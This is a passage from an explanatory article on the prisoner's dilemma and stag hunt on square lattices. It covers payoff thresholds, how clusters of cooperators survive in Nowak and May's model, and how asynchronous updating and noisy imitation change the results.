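# Cooperation and defection on square lattices: the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt among neighbours

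## The two games, the lattice and the rules for changing strategy

The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are games in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Evolutionary game theory studies what happens when a whole population plays such a game repeatedly and the strategies that earn more spread, either because successful animals leave more offspring or because people imitate whoever does well. In the simplest models, everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. Spatial models instead put each player on one site of a square grid, or lattice, and let it play only with the players next to it. Nowak and May's 1992 lattice model, in which cooperators survived in a prisoner's dilemma that was expected to eliminate them, led to a large literature. Physicists wrote much of it because they already knew grids of sites that flip between two states from studying magnets.

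A model of this kind combines a game, a network that fixes who plays whom, and a rule by which players change strategy. Small differences in these choices can reverse a result. In *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation*, Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2008) traced several apparent contradictions in the literature to such differences alone.

### The payoffs

Four payoffs define each game. Two cooperators who meet earn R each (the reward), and two defectors earn P each (the punishment). When a cooperator meets a defector, the defector earns T (the temptation) and the cooperator earns S (the sucker's payoff). The game is a prisoner's dilemma if T > R > P > S and a stag hunt if R > T > P > S. For the prisoner's dilemma, Szabó and Tőke (1998), in *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game on a square lattice*, also require 2R > T + S, which means that two cooperators together earn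 more than a cooperator and a defector do.

The review *Evolutionary game theory* (Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez, 2009) gives a numerical example of each game. The entries are the row player's earnings.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 (R) | 0 (S) |
| Defect | 5 (T) | 1 (P) |

| Stag hunt | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt stag (cooperate) | 6 (R) | 1 (S) |
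| Hunt hare (defect) | 5 (T) | 2 (P) |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player facing a cooperator earns 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating, while a player facing a defector earns 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection earns more whatever the other player does, so it is the dominant strategy. If both players reason this way, each gets 1, although each would have earned 3 if both had cooperated. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing alone.

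The stag hunt comes from a story of Rousseau's in which two people hunt a stag that neither can bring down alone, and either can leave to catch a hare, which takes only one person. Against a stag hunter, hunting stag earns 6 and hunting hare earns 5; against a hare hunter, hunting hare earns 2 and hunting stag earns 1. Each player does best by matching the other, so there are two stable outcomes, and the payoffs alone do not determine which one the players reach. A player gains nothing by betraying a partner who cooperates, so the obstacle to cooperation is the risk that the partner will not cooperate.

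Authors usually subtract P from every entry and divide by R − P, so that R = 1, P = 0 and only S and T are needed to describe the game. The prisoner's dilemma above becomes S = −0.5, T = 2, and the stag hunt becomes S = −0.25, T = 0.75. On this scale S lies between −1 and 0 in both games, while T lies between 1 and 2 in the prisoner's dilemma and between 0 and 1 in the stag hunt. A game with S above 0 and T above 1 is the snowdrift game (also called hawk-dove), in which the best choice is the opposite of the other player's. It matters here mainly because it borders on the prisoner's dilemma.

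### What happens when everyone meets everyone

Take a well-mixed population in which a share x of the players cooperate. A cooperator earns x + (1 − x)S per game on average, and a defector earns xT. The standard model of how x then changes is the replicator equation,

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x(1-x)(f_C - f_D),$$

where f_C and f_D are the average earnings of cooperators and defectors. It holds for an infinite population without mutation, in which a strategy grows in proportion to its payoff advantage. Cooperators gain ground whenever f_C − f_D, which works out as S + x(1 − S − T), is positive.

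Plotted against x, that difference is a straight line. It equals S when almost nobody cooperates and 1 − T when almost everybody does. In the prisoner's dilemma both of these are negative, so the line never rises above zero and defection takes over from any start that includes some defectors. In the stag hunt S is still negative but 1 − T is positive. The line crosses zero at

$$x = \frac{S}{S+T-1}.$$

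Above this share of cooperators, cooperation takes over; below it, defection does.

For the stag hunt in the table, the threshold is −0.25 / (−0.25 + 0.75 − 1) = 0.5. The original payoffs are consistent with this. With 60% stag hunters, stag earns 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 1 = 4.0 and hare earns 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 2 = 3.8, so stag spreads. With 40%, stag earns 3.0 and hare earns 3.2, so the stag hunters disappear. A harsher version, with S = −0.65 and T = 0.65, has a threshold of 0.65, so a well-mixed population that starts half and half ends up hunting hare.

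The threshold also bears on a distinction that economists draw between the two stable outcomes. All-stag is the efficient one, because everybody earns more. All-hare is risk-dominant if hare is the better choice against a partner who is equally likely to do either, which is the same as saying that the threshold lies above one half. (The review by Roca and colleagues calls hare risk-dominant in the table above, but by this test the two strategies tie.)

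### Hardin's pasture

Writers on the environment often treat the prisoner's dilemma as a small model of the tragedy of the commons, a phrase that the ecologist Garrett Hardin made famous. Hardin (1968), in *The Tragedy of the Commons*, imagines a pasture open to all, on which each herdsman asks what he would gain by adding one more animal. He keeps all the proceeds, a utility of nearly +1. The overgrazing does about as much harm, but all the herdsmen share it, so he bears only a fraction of −1. Each herdsman therefore keeps adding animals until the pasture is ruined. Hardin's remedy was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", with taxes as the model.

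Ostrom (1990), in *Reflections on the commons*, the opening chapter of a book on how communities manage shared resources, reduces the commons problem to two herders. If each grazes half of what the meadow can feed, each makes a profit of 10. If both graze as much as they like, both make nothing. If only one holds back, he loses 1 and the other makes 11. This is a mild prisoner's dilemma, with T = 1.1 and S = −0.1 on the usual scale. Szabó and Fáth (2007), in *Evolutionary games on graphs*, class the commons problem with the prisoner's dilemma because in both a central planner could improve on the stable outcome, but individual incentives would undo the improvement.

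Hardin's pasture has many herdsmen, and it is disputed whether the dilemma survives with more than two players. Diekert (2012), in *The Tragedy of the Commons from a Game-Theoretic Perspective*, set out Hardin's story as a table with one herder against all the others and found that universal defection was not an equilibrium. He also pointed out that if the pasture is open to anybody, each herder's effect on the rest is negligible and there is hardly a game to analyse. Carrozzo Magli, Della Posta and Manfredi (2021), in *The Tragedy of the Commons as a Prisoner's Dilemma*, answered that the table treats the others as a single player. In their version, each of N herders who adds a cow gains 1 and reduces everyone's payoff, his own included, by 2/N. With ten herders, adding the cow is worth 0.8 to its owner whatever the others do, so defection still dominates, yet all ten end up with 0 where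 restraint would have given them 1. They assume that damage grows in proportion to the number of cows, and accept that a pasture which collapses suddenly past some threshold can turn the game into hawk-dove.

A second difference, which is harder to repair, is that a pasture or a fishery is a stock that grows back and shrinks when people take more than the regrowth, so overuse today lowers everyone's earnings tomorrow. The payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma stay the same however often people defect. In the fishery model that Diekert describes, two identical fishers run the stock down until neither makes a profit. If one has lower costs, he stops at the stock level where his rival would find it worth coming back, and some profit remains. Nothing in T, R, P and S corresponds to that stock level. Ostrom objected on policy grounds that prisoners cannot change the rules that the district attorney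 has set, whereas people who share a meadow sometimes can change theirs. Research collected in the National Academies' *The Drama of the Commons* (2002) supports her at least in showing that real commons do not always admit everyone. Public goods games, in which a whole group shares one pot, are closer to the pasture than any two-player game.

### The lattice

Each site of a square lattice holds one player. On the four-neighbour lattice, a player interacts with the sites that share a side with its own, and on the eight-neighbour lattice, also with those that share only a corner. Many papers call these the von Neumann and Moore neighbourhoods. Researchers join the left edge of the grid to the right and the top to the bottom so that players at the edges have as many neighbours as the rest. Morsky and Bauch (2019), in *Truncation selection and diffusion on lattices*, used 50 by 50 sites, and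 Roca and colleagues used 10,000 players. Szabó and Tőke used up to 1,000 sites on a side, because near the point where one strategy dies out, random fluctuations swamp the results from small grids.

In each round a player uses one strategy against all k neighbours and adds up the payoffs. If a share y of those neighbours cooperate, a cooperator earns k(y + (1 − y)S) and a defector earns kyT. These are the well-mixed formulas multiplied by k, with the local share y in place of the population's share x. A lattice can help cooperators because adjacent players can have very different values of y.

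The two neighbourhoods differ in clustering coefficient as well as size. The clustering coefficient of a network is the probability that two neighbours of a player are also neighbours of each other. On the four-neighbour lattice it is 0, because no two neighbours of a player share a side. On the eight-neighbour lattice, where sites that touch at a corner also count as neighbours, it is 3/7, or about 0.43. A player's eight neighbours form 28 pairs, of which eight share a side and four (north and east, for instance) touch at a corner, so 12 of the 28 pairs are neighbours. The coefficient describes the network and does not measure whether cooperators sit together in clusters.

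The timing of updates is a separate choice. With simultaneous updating, all players play, compare payoffs and then update their strategies at once, so the population moves in generations. With one-at-a-time updating, the computer repeatedly picks a random player, who alone revises its strategy. To compare the two schemes fairly, Roca and colleagues define one time step of one-at-a-time updating as N single updates, where N is the number of players.

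### How players change strategy

Under the copy-the-best rule, also called unconditional imitation, a player takes the strategy of its highest-earning neighbour if that neighbour earned more than it did. The rule is deterministic, except perhaps in breaking ties. The player has to know every neighbour's strategy and total earnings, but it need not understand the game.

Noisy copying needs less information. Player X picks one neighbour Y at random, compares their earnings E_X and E_Y, and adopts Y's strategy with probability

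$$W = \frac{1}{1+\exp[-(E_Y-E_X)/K]}.$$

If X and Y earned the same, the probability W that X copies Y is one half. When K is close to zero, X nearly always copies Y if Y earned more and almost never if Y earned less. When K is large, the choice is close to a coin toss. At any K above zero, a player will sometimes copy somebody who earned less. Physicists often call this the Fermi rule and write β for 1/K.

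Halving every payoff has the same effect as doubling K, so values of K can only be compared when the payoffs are on the same scale. Morsky and Bauch average a player's earnings over its neighbours, while Szabó and Tőke add them up. On a four-neighbour lattice, Morsky and Bauch's K of 1 is therefore equivalent to a K of 4 for Szabó and Tőke, who only used values below 1. The payoff scale doesn't affect copy-the-best, since multiplying all the earnings by the same positive number doesn't change who earns the most.

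Under the replicator rule, as in noisy copying, a player picks one random neighbour, but copies it only if it earned more, with a probability proportional to the difference in payoff. In a large well-mixed population this rule reproduces the replicator equation, so it is the natural baseline for measuring the effect of a lattice.

A player who uses best reply looks at its neighbours' current strategies, works out from the payoff table which strategy would earn more against them, and switches to that one. It ignores actual earnings, but it must know the payoff table, which a player who copies doesn't need. Best reply can also bring back a strategy that nobody uses any more, whereas under any copying rule a lattice that has become all cooperators or all defectors stays that way.

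The rules can produce different choices from the same position. An example is a straight border between cooperators and defectors on the four-neighbour lattice, in the prisoner's dilemma with S = −0.5 and T = 2. A defector on the border has one cooperating neighbour and earns 2. The cooperator facing it has three cooperating neighbours and one defecting one, and earns 3 − 0.5 = 2.5. None of the defector's other neighbours earns more than 2, so under copy-the-best the defector becomes a cooperator at once. Under noisy copying with K = 0.5, it has a one in four chance of picking the cooperator and then a 73% chance of copying it, about 18% altogether. Under best reply it keeps defecting, because cooperating with one cooperator and three defectors would earn it −0.5.

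In the prisoner's dilemma, a best-replying player defects whatever its neighbours do, because defection dominates. In the stag hunt, it hunts stag when the share of stag hunters among its neighbours exceeds S/(S + T − 1), the same threshold that determines which strategy takes over a well-mixed population. For the stag hunt in the table, this means at least three of its four neighbours must hunt stag.

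### Two conventions that move the thresholds

Many lattice studies use the weak prisoner's dilemma, in which S = P = 0 and only T, often written b, varies above 1. This game lies on the border between the prisoner's dilemma and the snowdrift game, and a cooperator who meets a defector earns as much as it would by defecting. It is therefore the easiest case for cooperation, and a threshold measured there does not carry over to games with a negative S. On the eight-neighbour lattice, for example, a cooperator on a straight border has five cooperating neighbours and a defector has three, so the cooperator earns more as long as 5 + 3S > 3T. This holds for T below 5/3, or about 1.67, in the weak version, but only below about 1.47 when S = −0.2.

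Some models also let each player play a round against itself. Szabó and Tőke do this, following Nowak and May. A cooperator earns 1 from this round and a defector earns nothing. On their four-neighbour lattice, a lone defector among cooperators earns 4b and a cooperator in the same spot earns 5, so defecting there earns more only if b is above 1.25. Without the extra round, any b above 1 would be enough. On a straight border in the eight-neighbour lattice, the extra round raises the cooperator's earnings in the weak game from 5 to 6 while the defector still earns 3b, so the value of b above which the defector earns more rises from 5/3 to 2.

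## How a block of cooperators survives among defectors

In each round of Nowak and May's 1992 model, every player plays the weak prisoner's dilemma (S = P = 0) with its eight neighbours and once with itself, and then all players apply the copy-the-best rule at the same time. The model involves no chance, so the starting pattern and the value of T determine everything that follows. Nowak and Sigmund (1999), in *Games on Grids*, trace the idea of a territorial game to Robert Axelrod, who put players on a grid in his 1984 book *The Evolution of Cooperation*. Axelrod's players met the same neighbours repeatedly and could answer one defection with another. Nowak and May's players have no memory and cannot retaliate, so cooperators in their model can survive only because of where they sit.

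### The payoffs around a 3×3 block

The arithmetic is easier without the round against oneself. Put nine cooperators in a 3×3 block and fill the rest of the lattice with defectors. The cooperator in the centre touches eight others and earns 8. One in the middle of a side touches five and earns 5, and one at a corner touches three and earns 3. A defector opposite the middle of a side touches three cooperators and earns 3T, which is the most any defector can make here. The totals look like this, with plain numbers for cooperators and multiples of T for defectors:

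$$\begin{array}{ccccc} T & 2T & 3T & 2T & T\\ 2T & 3 & 5 & 3 & 2T\\ 3T & 5 & 8 & 5 & 3T\\ 2T & 3 & 5 & 3 & 2T\\ T & 2T & 3T & 2T & T \end{array}$$

A defector along one of the block's sides has a neighbouring cooperator that earns 5, while the highest-earning defector among itself and its neighbours earns 3T. It becomes a cooperator if 5 > 3T, so the block grows when T is below 5/3. The four defectors diagonal to the block's corners compare a cooperator's 3 with a defector's 2T. If T is below 3/2, they also become cooperators and the block grows into a full 5×5 square. If T is between 3/2 and 5/3, they remain defectors and the block becomes a 5×5 square without its corners, which has 21 cooperators.

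From T = 5/3 to T = 8/3, no player changes strategy. The defectors opposite the sides earn at least as much as any neighbouring cooperator, so they keep defecting. At T = 2, a corner cooperator earns only 3 next to a defector earning 6. But all eight cooperators on the rim touch the centre, who earns 8, and under copy-the-best each player copies only the highest earner in its neighbourhood, so they keep cooperating. Above T = 8/3, the defectors' 3T exceeds 8. The rim defects in one step, and the centre, now surrounded by defectors, defects in the next.

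The upper limit of 8/3 does not depend on S, because all the centre's neighbours are cooperators. The lower limit falls when S is negative, as it does for any straight border. In the strict prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, a cooperator in the middle of a side earns 15 and the defector opposite earns 3 × 5 + 5 × 1 = 20, so the block cannot grow. The centre earns 24, so the block does not shrink either. When T lies between 1 and 2, as in most studies, an isolated 3×3 block never disappears.

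The same holds for any full rectangle at least three sites wide each way, but not for anything smaller. A lone cooperator earns nothing and disappears at once. In a 2×2 block every cooperator earns 3 and the best defector earns 2T, so the block grows below T = 3/2 and vanishes above it. A 2×3 block has two members who earn 5, so it survives up to T = 5/3. Above that, a cluster survives only if at least one member has no defecting neighbour. In *Spatial Games*, a chapter of his textbook *Evolutionary Dynamics*, Nowak (2006) describes a group of ten cooperators that, for T between 3/2 and 5/3, travels across a field of defectors, losing members at the back and gaining them at the front. When two such groups collide, cooperation can spread across the lattice.

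### One defector in a field of cooperators

A single defector among cooperators earns 8T. Its eight neighbours earn 7 each, and the cooperators beyond them earn 8 each. If T is above 1, the defector earns the most, so all its neighbours copy it.

This success ruins it. In the new 3×3 square of defectors, the one in the centre earns nothing, those on the sides earn 3T and those at the corners earn 5T. The cooperators just outside earn between 5 and 7 according to their position, and the next row out earns 8. Nowak works out what follows:

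| T | What the 3×3 square of defectors does |
|---|---|
| 1 to 6/5 | Shrinks back to one defector, which then spreads again |
| 6/5 to 7/5 | Becomes a cross of five, then one defector, which then spreads again |
| 7/5 to 8/5 | Stays as it is |
| Above 8/5 | Grows to 5×5 and keeps growing |

The thresholds come from comparing a corner defector's total, 5T, with the totals of nearby cooperators. A defector on a side has no cooperating neighbour earning more than 6, so it goes back to cooperating only if 5T is below 6. A corner defector has a cooperating neighbour earning 7, so it goes back only if T is below 7/5. The square grows once 5T exceeds 8, because the cooperators beside a corner defector then have no cooperating neighbour that earns as much as it does.

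When each player also plays a round against itself, cooperators in the second row from a lone defector earn 9, so the defector converts its neighbours only if T is above 9/8. Below that, it stays a single site. Szabó and Fáth show a lattice at T = 1.05 with scattered defectors that do not spread.

### Where both sides advance

A large square of defectors surrounded by cooperators has straight sides, where cooperators advance as long as T is below 5/3. The defector at each corner touches five cooperators and earns 5T, while the cooperators next to it have cooperating neighbours who earn 8, so defectors advance from the corners when T is above 8/5. If T lies between 8/5 and 5/3, cooperators advance along the sides while defectors advance from the corners.

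When each player also plays a round against itself, the limit for straight borders rises to 2 and the comparison at the corners becomes 5T against 9. Both sides therefore advance when T is between 9/5 and 2, a range three times as wide as without the extra round, which may be why Nowak and May's version became the famous one. Nowak's chapter leaves out the extra round, and its thresholds of 8/5 and 5/3 are correct for eight neighbours, but one passage compares 5T with 9 and 3T with 6, which are the comparisons with the extra round included. The 3×3 block's totals change to 9 at the centre, 6 at the sides and 4 at the corners, so the block grows below T = 2, stays the same from 2 to 3 and disappears above 3.

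In this range the lattice never settles. Cooperators gain wherever the border is straight, but their gains create new corners, from which defectors push back. Similarly, according to the simulation site EvoLudo, cooperator clusters can expand along straight boundaries but are open to invasion along ragged ones. Clusters of both kinds grow, collide and break apart, yet Nowak and May found that the share of cooperators hovers around 0.318, almost regardless of the starting mix.

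They could partly explain the number. If the run starts with one defector in the middle of a field of cooperators, the pattern keeps its symmetry and grows into something like a Persian carpet. After t steps, when t is a power of 2, the region that the defectors have invaded is a plain square about 2t + 1 sites wide. Over the next t steps its corners move outwards and its sides fall back, until it is a square again at twice the size. Part of the way through, i steps after the plain square, the region fits inside a square 2t + 1 + 2i wide. Cooperators hold roughly four strips of it, one on each side, each 2i deep and 2t + 1 − 2i long. Writing s for i/t and letting t become large, the cooperators' share is 4s(1 − s)/(1 + s)², and its average over the whole doubling is

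$$4\int_0^1 \frac{s(1-s)}{(1+s)^2}\,ds = 12\ln 2 - 8 \approx 0.318.$$

The estimate ignores all the finer structure inside the carpet. It also matches the share that irregular starting patterns produce, and Nowak and May did not know why. The symmetric carpets form only if all players update simultaneously, an assumption that critics soon attacked.

Later simulations reproduce the chaotic range of T and the share of cooperators. Kolotev, Malyutin and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic fractals in spatial evolutionary games*, ran the version with the extra round from 25 random starts for each value of T, discarded the first 1,000 steps and averaged over up to 20,000 more. The share of cooperators dropped from between 0.7 and 0.9 to about 0.3 as T passed 9/5. *Hamming distance as a measure of spatial chaos in evolutionary games* (2023) reports chaotic behaviour for T above 1.8 and up to 2 on a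 lattice of 999 by 999 sites.

Kolotev and colleagues also found that the total length of the border between cooperators and defectors grows in proportion to the area of the lattice. They conclude that the border is a fractal that fills the plane. But any pattern made of clusters of a limited typical size has a border proportional to its area, which would explain at least part of the result more simply. Either way, straight edges, the only place where cooperators have the advantage, never get very long.

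### Why cooperation falls in steps

T can change smoothly, but the lattice responds to it only at certain values. A cooperator's total is a whole number n, and a defector's is a whole number m times T. A small rise in T changes somebody's decision only if it takes mT past n, which happens when T equals the fraction n/m. With eight neighbours and no extra round, there are ten such values between 1 and 2:

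8/7, 7/6, 6/5, 5/4, 4/3, 7/5, 3/2, 8/5, 5/3 and 7/4.

Nowak lists an eleventh value, 9/5, but it requires a cooperator who earns 9, which is possible only with the extra round. For all T between two consecutive values, the same starting pattern leads to the same history. A graph of cooperation against T is therefore a series of flat stretches with jumps between them.

When T is below 8/5, cooperators advance along straight edges and defectors cannot expand for good, but some defectors can survive where two advancing fronts meet. Each front moves one site per step, so the gap between them narrows by two sites at a time. The gap closes if it is an even number of sites wide, but an odd gap leaves a line of defectors one site thick. Each defector in that line touches six cooperators and earns 6T, while the cooperators beside it earn only 5, so it has no reason to change. The cooperators beside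 the line have cooperating neighbours that earn 8, so they don't change either as long as 6T is below 8, which means T is below 4/3. Above 4/3, they defect and the line widens to three sites. Its outer defectors then earn only 3T and switch back, so the line returns to one site.

Nowak's simulations on a 100×100 lattice follow this closely. At T = 1.10, isolated, unchanging lines of defectors run through a mostly cooperative lattice. At 1.24 the lines begin to connect. At 1.35 they form a network that pulses between one and three sites thick, and at 1.55 the network is irregular and no longer moves. At 1.65 most players defect, with about 30% cooperating, and the pattern never stops changing. At 1.70 the pattern is static again, with a few clusters of cooperators among defectors.

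The long-run share of cooperators is independent of the starting mix only in the range where both sides advance. Szabó and Fáth compared T = 1.35 with T = 1.65 on a lattice of a million sites. At 1.35 the final share of cooperators depended on their starting share, whereas at 1.65 it was the same for nearly all starting mixes. When few players cooperated at the start, the results also varied more from run to run, because they depended on whether a compact group of cooperators happened to be present.

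### Too few seeds, or blocks that cannot grow?

The 3×3 block can hold out at any T up to 8/3, yet cooperation all but vanishes at 5/3. Segovia-Martin (2026), in *Topological Traps in Evolutionary Games*, published in January, set out to find which clusters are responsible for what remains. He used a 100×100 lattice with eight neighbours and no extra round, started half the players as cooperators at random, and ran the model 1,000 times for each value of T. Each run lasted 100 time steps. A program then sorted the surviving clusters by shape. He repeated everything on a random network in which each of 10,000 players also has eight neighbours, but the neighbours are scattered at random. The average share of cooperators at the end was:

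| T | Square lattice | Random network |
|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | 0.937 | 0.917 |
| 1.30 | 0.903 | 0.434 |
| 1.50 | 0.901 | 0.071 |
| 1.60 | 0.430 | 0.002 |
| 1.65 | 0.209 | 0.003 |
| 1.67 | 0.0002 | 0.004 |
| 2.00 | 0.00001 | 0.0003 |

His full results show the flat stretches clearly. The lattice figures for T = 1.65 and 1.66 are identical, as are those for 1.67, 1.68 and 1.70, and nothing changes at 9/5. The figure of 0.43 at T = 1.60 may depend on how the program orders ties, because 1.60 is one of the ten break points. A corner defector there earns exactly 8, the same as a cooperator deep inside a cluster, and the rule as he states it doesn't specify which of the two a player should copy.

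When T was above 5/3, the only clusters of cooperators left on the lattice were full rectangles of 3×3 or more, as expected from the payoffs. These were very rare. At T = 1.67 there were 226 in 1,000 runs, about three quarters of them 3×3, and at T = 2.00 there were eight.

Segovia-Martin calls the collapse kinetic, meaning that it comes from what happens to clusters in the first few steps and not from any loss of the blocks' ability to survive. In a random start with half cooperators, the chance that nine given sites all cooperate is 1 in 512, so a lattice of 10,000 sites has about 20 cooperating 3×3 patches. Most of these have stray cooperators around them at the start. A defector opposite the middle of a side earns 3T from the block itself, but 5T if two strays are also next to it. At T = 1.67, 5T is 8.35, more than the 8 that the block's central cooperator earns, and the block loses that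 whole side. Nearly all the patches break up before the strays have gone. At the end there is about one block for every 85 patches in the starting lattices.

A change at T = 8/5 accounts well for the drop in cooperation between T = 1.55, where 88% still cooperated, and T = 1.65. Above 8/5, a defector touching five cooperators outearns everybody. Irregular clusters offer many such positions, so they stop spreading or fall apart. Blocks can still grow, because their straight edges advance throughout this interval.

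His results also suggest that some runs at T = 1.65 lost all their cooperators, though he does not draw this conclusion. The average share was 0.209, but the standard deviation between runs was 0.140, very large for a lattice of this size in a regime where the share should be nearly constant. If a fraction p of the runs ended at some common share a and the rest had no cooperators left, the average would be pa and the standard deviation a√(p(1 − p)). His two figures then give p = 0.69 and a = 0.30, and Nowak reports the same value of a as the long-run share for the same game on a lattice of the same size. The number of clusters per run, which averaged 64.6 with a standard deviation of 43.3, also gives p = 0.69. Most likely, about three runs in ten lost every cooperator early on, and the others had already reached the usual 30%.

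If that is right, longer runs would not change the 0.209, because a strategy that has died out cannot return under a copying rule. A larger lattice would raise the figure towards 0.30, since the chance that no seed survives anywhere shrinks as the area grows. If many of the runs were still filling up when they stopped, longer runs would raise it too. One hundred steps are too few to distinguish these explanations with confidence. Kolotev and colleagues discarded the first 1,000 steps before they began measuring.

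Scarce seeds explain less of the fall at T = 5/3, where cooperation dropped by a factor of nearly 1,000. On the reading above, surviving seeds did become scarcer, as the proportion of runs with any cooperators fell from about 69% to at most 23%. But a run with cooperators had about 3,000 of them at T = 1.65, whereas each surviving block at T = 1.67 had about ten members. Most of the fall therefore comes from the loss of growth. Below 5/3 one good seed can populate the lattice, but above it the seed never grows beyond a small rectangle. Segovia-Martin also describes growth as stopping at exactly 5/3, which fits poorly with his summary that the collapse near this point does not reflect a loss of growth capacity.

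Under copy-the-best, a block's edge advances one site per step whenever the cooperators' lead over the defectors, 5 − 3T, is positive. The edge moves as fast with a lead of 0.05 points as with a lead of 2, so growth doesn't slow gradually as T approaches 5/3. It stops completely when T reaches 5/3 and the cooperators are no longer ahead.

The length of the runs hardly matters above 5/3, because no clusters were still changing at the end. The starting mix does matter there, and the result of 0.0002 applies only to runs that began with half the players cooperating, as all of his did. Nowak's picture for T = 1.70, which also began half and half on a 100×100 lattice, shows a few surviving clusters, more than an average of 0.23 per run would suggest.

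### Eight neighbours without a lattice

Cooperation declines at a much lower T on the random network than on the lattice. At T = 1.50 it is 7% on the random network and 90% on the lattice. Every player has eight neighbours in both cases, so the difference comes from how those neighbours connect to one another. The clustering coefficient is 3/7 on the lattice but close to 0 on a large random network, where the links around each player branch like a tree.

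Clusters survive there as stars. A star is one cooperator, the hub, and all eight of its neighbours, like the 3×3 block. The hub earns 8, as the centre of the block does. But the outer members, which Segovia-Martin calls leaves, touch no cooperator except the hub and earn 1 each, while the outer members of the block earn 3 or 5. A defector next to a leaf usually touches only that one cooperator and earns T.

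With these totals, the star is harder to destroy than the block but cannot grow. Its leaves copy the hub as long as T is below 8, so the star can last up to that value, while the block fails at T = 8/3. A defector outside never joins, because the only cooperator it sees earns 1 while the defector earns T. On the lattice, an advancing edge needs border cooperators who support one another and have five cooperating neighbours each, and a branching network has no such border.

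An incomplete star can also fill in its missing leaves. A hub with m cooperating leaves earns m, and a defecting neighbour of the hub who touches q cooperators, including the hub, earns qT. The neighbour starts cooperating if m > qT. With T = 1.6, a hub with five cooperating leaves converts a neighbour who touches no other cooperator, since 5 > 1.6, and one who touches a single stray cooperator, since 5 > 3.2. It fails to convert one who touches three strays, who earns 6.4. (Segovia-Martin writes that five leaves already fail against one stray at this T, but his own inequality contradicts this.) As T rises, fewer strays are enough to block a star, so more stars remain incomplete and disappear.

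Above T = 1.6, most of the surviving clusters were single stars or pairs of joined hubs with fourteen leaves in total. Each run had two or three of them over most of the range up to T = 1.95, about ten times the number of blocks on the lattice at T = 1.67. The random network therefore has more cooperation than the lattice once T exceeds 5/3, though still below 1%. Segovia-Martin used the same random network for every run, so the exact counts may be specific to it. He conjectures that on any network where all players have the same number of neighbours, the most common survivors at high T will contain a cooperator whose neighbours all cooperate. There is good reason to expect this with the rule used here, because such a player earns the most a cooperator can and its neighbours copy whoever earns the most.

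## What chance and timing do to the clusters

In Nowak and May's model, cooperators advance along straight edges, which stay straight only because every player updates at the same instant. In *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations* (1993), Huberman and Glance dropped simultaneous updating, and cooperation vanished. They argued that few social systems have a global clock. People and animals act at different times, often on outdated information, so a pattern that depends on everyone updating together may not occur outside a simulation.

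Huberman and Glance kept Nowak and May's original game, in which each player plays its eight neighbours and itself, then copies the best scorer among them. They ran it on a 99 by 99 lattice with one defector in the middle. When all players updated simultaneously, the Persian carpet pattern appeared again. When at most one player updated at a time, comparing its neighbours' current scores, everybody was defecting within about a hundred generations. They reported the same result for any starting pattern with at least one defector. They also let players act on old scores, and the longer the delay, the more players cooperated in the end.

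Huberman and Glance do not state the value of T in their experiment, but it must lie between 9/5 and 2, because a single defector grows into a carpet only in that range.

### What happens to a straight edge

When T = 1.85 and the border between cooperators and defectors is straight, a cooperator on the border earns 6, counting the round it plays against itself, and the defector opposite earns 3 × 1.85 = 5.55. If all players update together, the whole row of defectors switches to cooperation and the border stays straight.

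If players update one at a time, a single defector switches to cooperating first. The defectors on either side of it now touch four cooperators instead of three and earn 7.4, while the best-paid cooperator within their view earns 7, so they keep defecting. The player who switched sees the same payoffs and goes back to defecting at its next turn, so the border fluctuates without advancing. Defectors still advance from the corners, while cooperators, who in this range had gained ground only along straight edges, now gain none.

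The same arithmetic gives the values of T at which a ragged edge can still move forward. After one player has stepped forward, its neighbours follow if 4T is below 7, or T below 7/4. Without the extra round, they follow only if 4T is below 6, or T below 3/2. A defector between two players who have stepped forward touches five cooperators, and without the extra round it switches to cooperation only if 5T is below 7, or T below 7/5. Cooperators should therefore do well at low T even when players don't all update at once.

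Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Sandholm (2024), in *Robustness and fragility*, a chapter of a textbook on simulating such games, ran the comparison on an 81 by 81 grid under copy-the-best. Their baseline was T = 1.85 with the extra round and simultaneous updating, where about 32% of players cooperate. They then changed one assumption at a time:

- With one-at-a-time updating, no cooperation survived. They cite a 1996 study by Mukherji and colleagues, in which it was enough for about 15% of the players to be out of step.
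- Without the round against oneself, cooperation also failed, as it must, since straight edges then stop advancing at T = 5/3.
- Raising P from 0 to 0.1 had the same effect. A defector on a straight border then earns 0.6 more, which makes 6.15 against the cooperator's 6.
- When each revising player had a 4% chance of choosing at random, cooperation fell to about 15%. At 5% it fell to about 3%, nearly all of it from the random choices themselves.

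In the second and third cases, a few small clusters could survive if nearly all players cooperated at the start, but a little noise removed them. Izquierdo and colleagues then lowered T to 1.3 and made all four changes at once, with a 5% rate of random choices. When 25% of players cooperated at the start, more than half cooperated in the long run.

Nowak, Bonhoeffer and May replied to Huberman and Glance in 1994 with a model in which players chose their strategies partly by chance. A player took up a strategy with a probability equal to that strategy's share of all the payoffs earned in the neighbourhood, so the highest earner was the most likely to be copied but not certain to be. They also tried triangular and cubic lattices and sites scattered at random. According to Szabó and Fáth's summary of the results, cooperation survived some randomness.

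Huberman and Glance's objection applies to the carpets and the constant cooperator share of 0.318, which occur in the narrow range of T where both cooperators and defectors can spread. It does not apply at lower values of T, so their remark that one defector is always enough was too general.

### Copying with mistakes

When only the timing changes, players still inspect all their neighbours and never misjudge a payoff. Szabó and Tőke also changed the rule, combining one-at-a-time updating with noisy copying. They kept the weak prisoner's dilemma and the round each player plays against itself, and measured the long-run share of cooperators at several values of T and K.

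Defectors die out below a lower threshold of T, cooperators die out above an upper one, and between these values both strategies survive in proportions that do not depend on the starting mix. With four neighbours and K = 0.5, both survive from T = 1.2687 to T = 1.6644. With K = 0.1, cooperators last until T = 1.8472, and at T = 1.4 they make up about half the population.

The lower threshold is surprising because it lies above 1. At K = 0.5 and T = 1.2, a lone defector among cooperators earns more than anybody near it, yet the population ends up cooperating completely. The lone defector earns 4T and its neighbours earn 4, so eventually one of them copies it. Each of the two defectors now touches only three cooperators and earns 3T. If T is below 4/3, this is less than the 4 that the surrounding cooperators earn, so one of the pair soon switches back. If the newcomer is the one left, the defector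 has in effect moved by one site.

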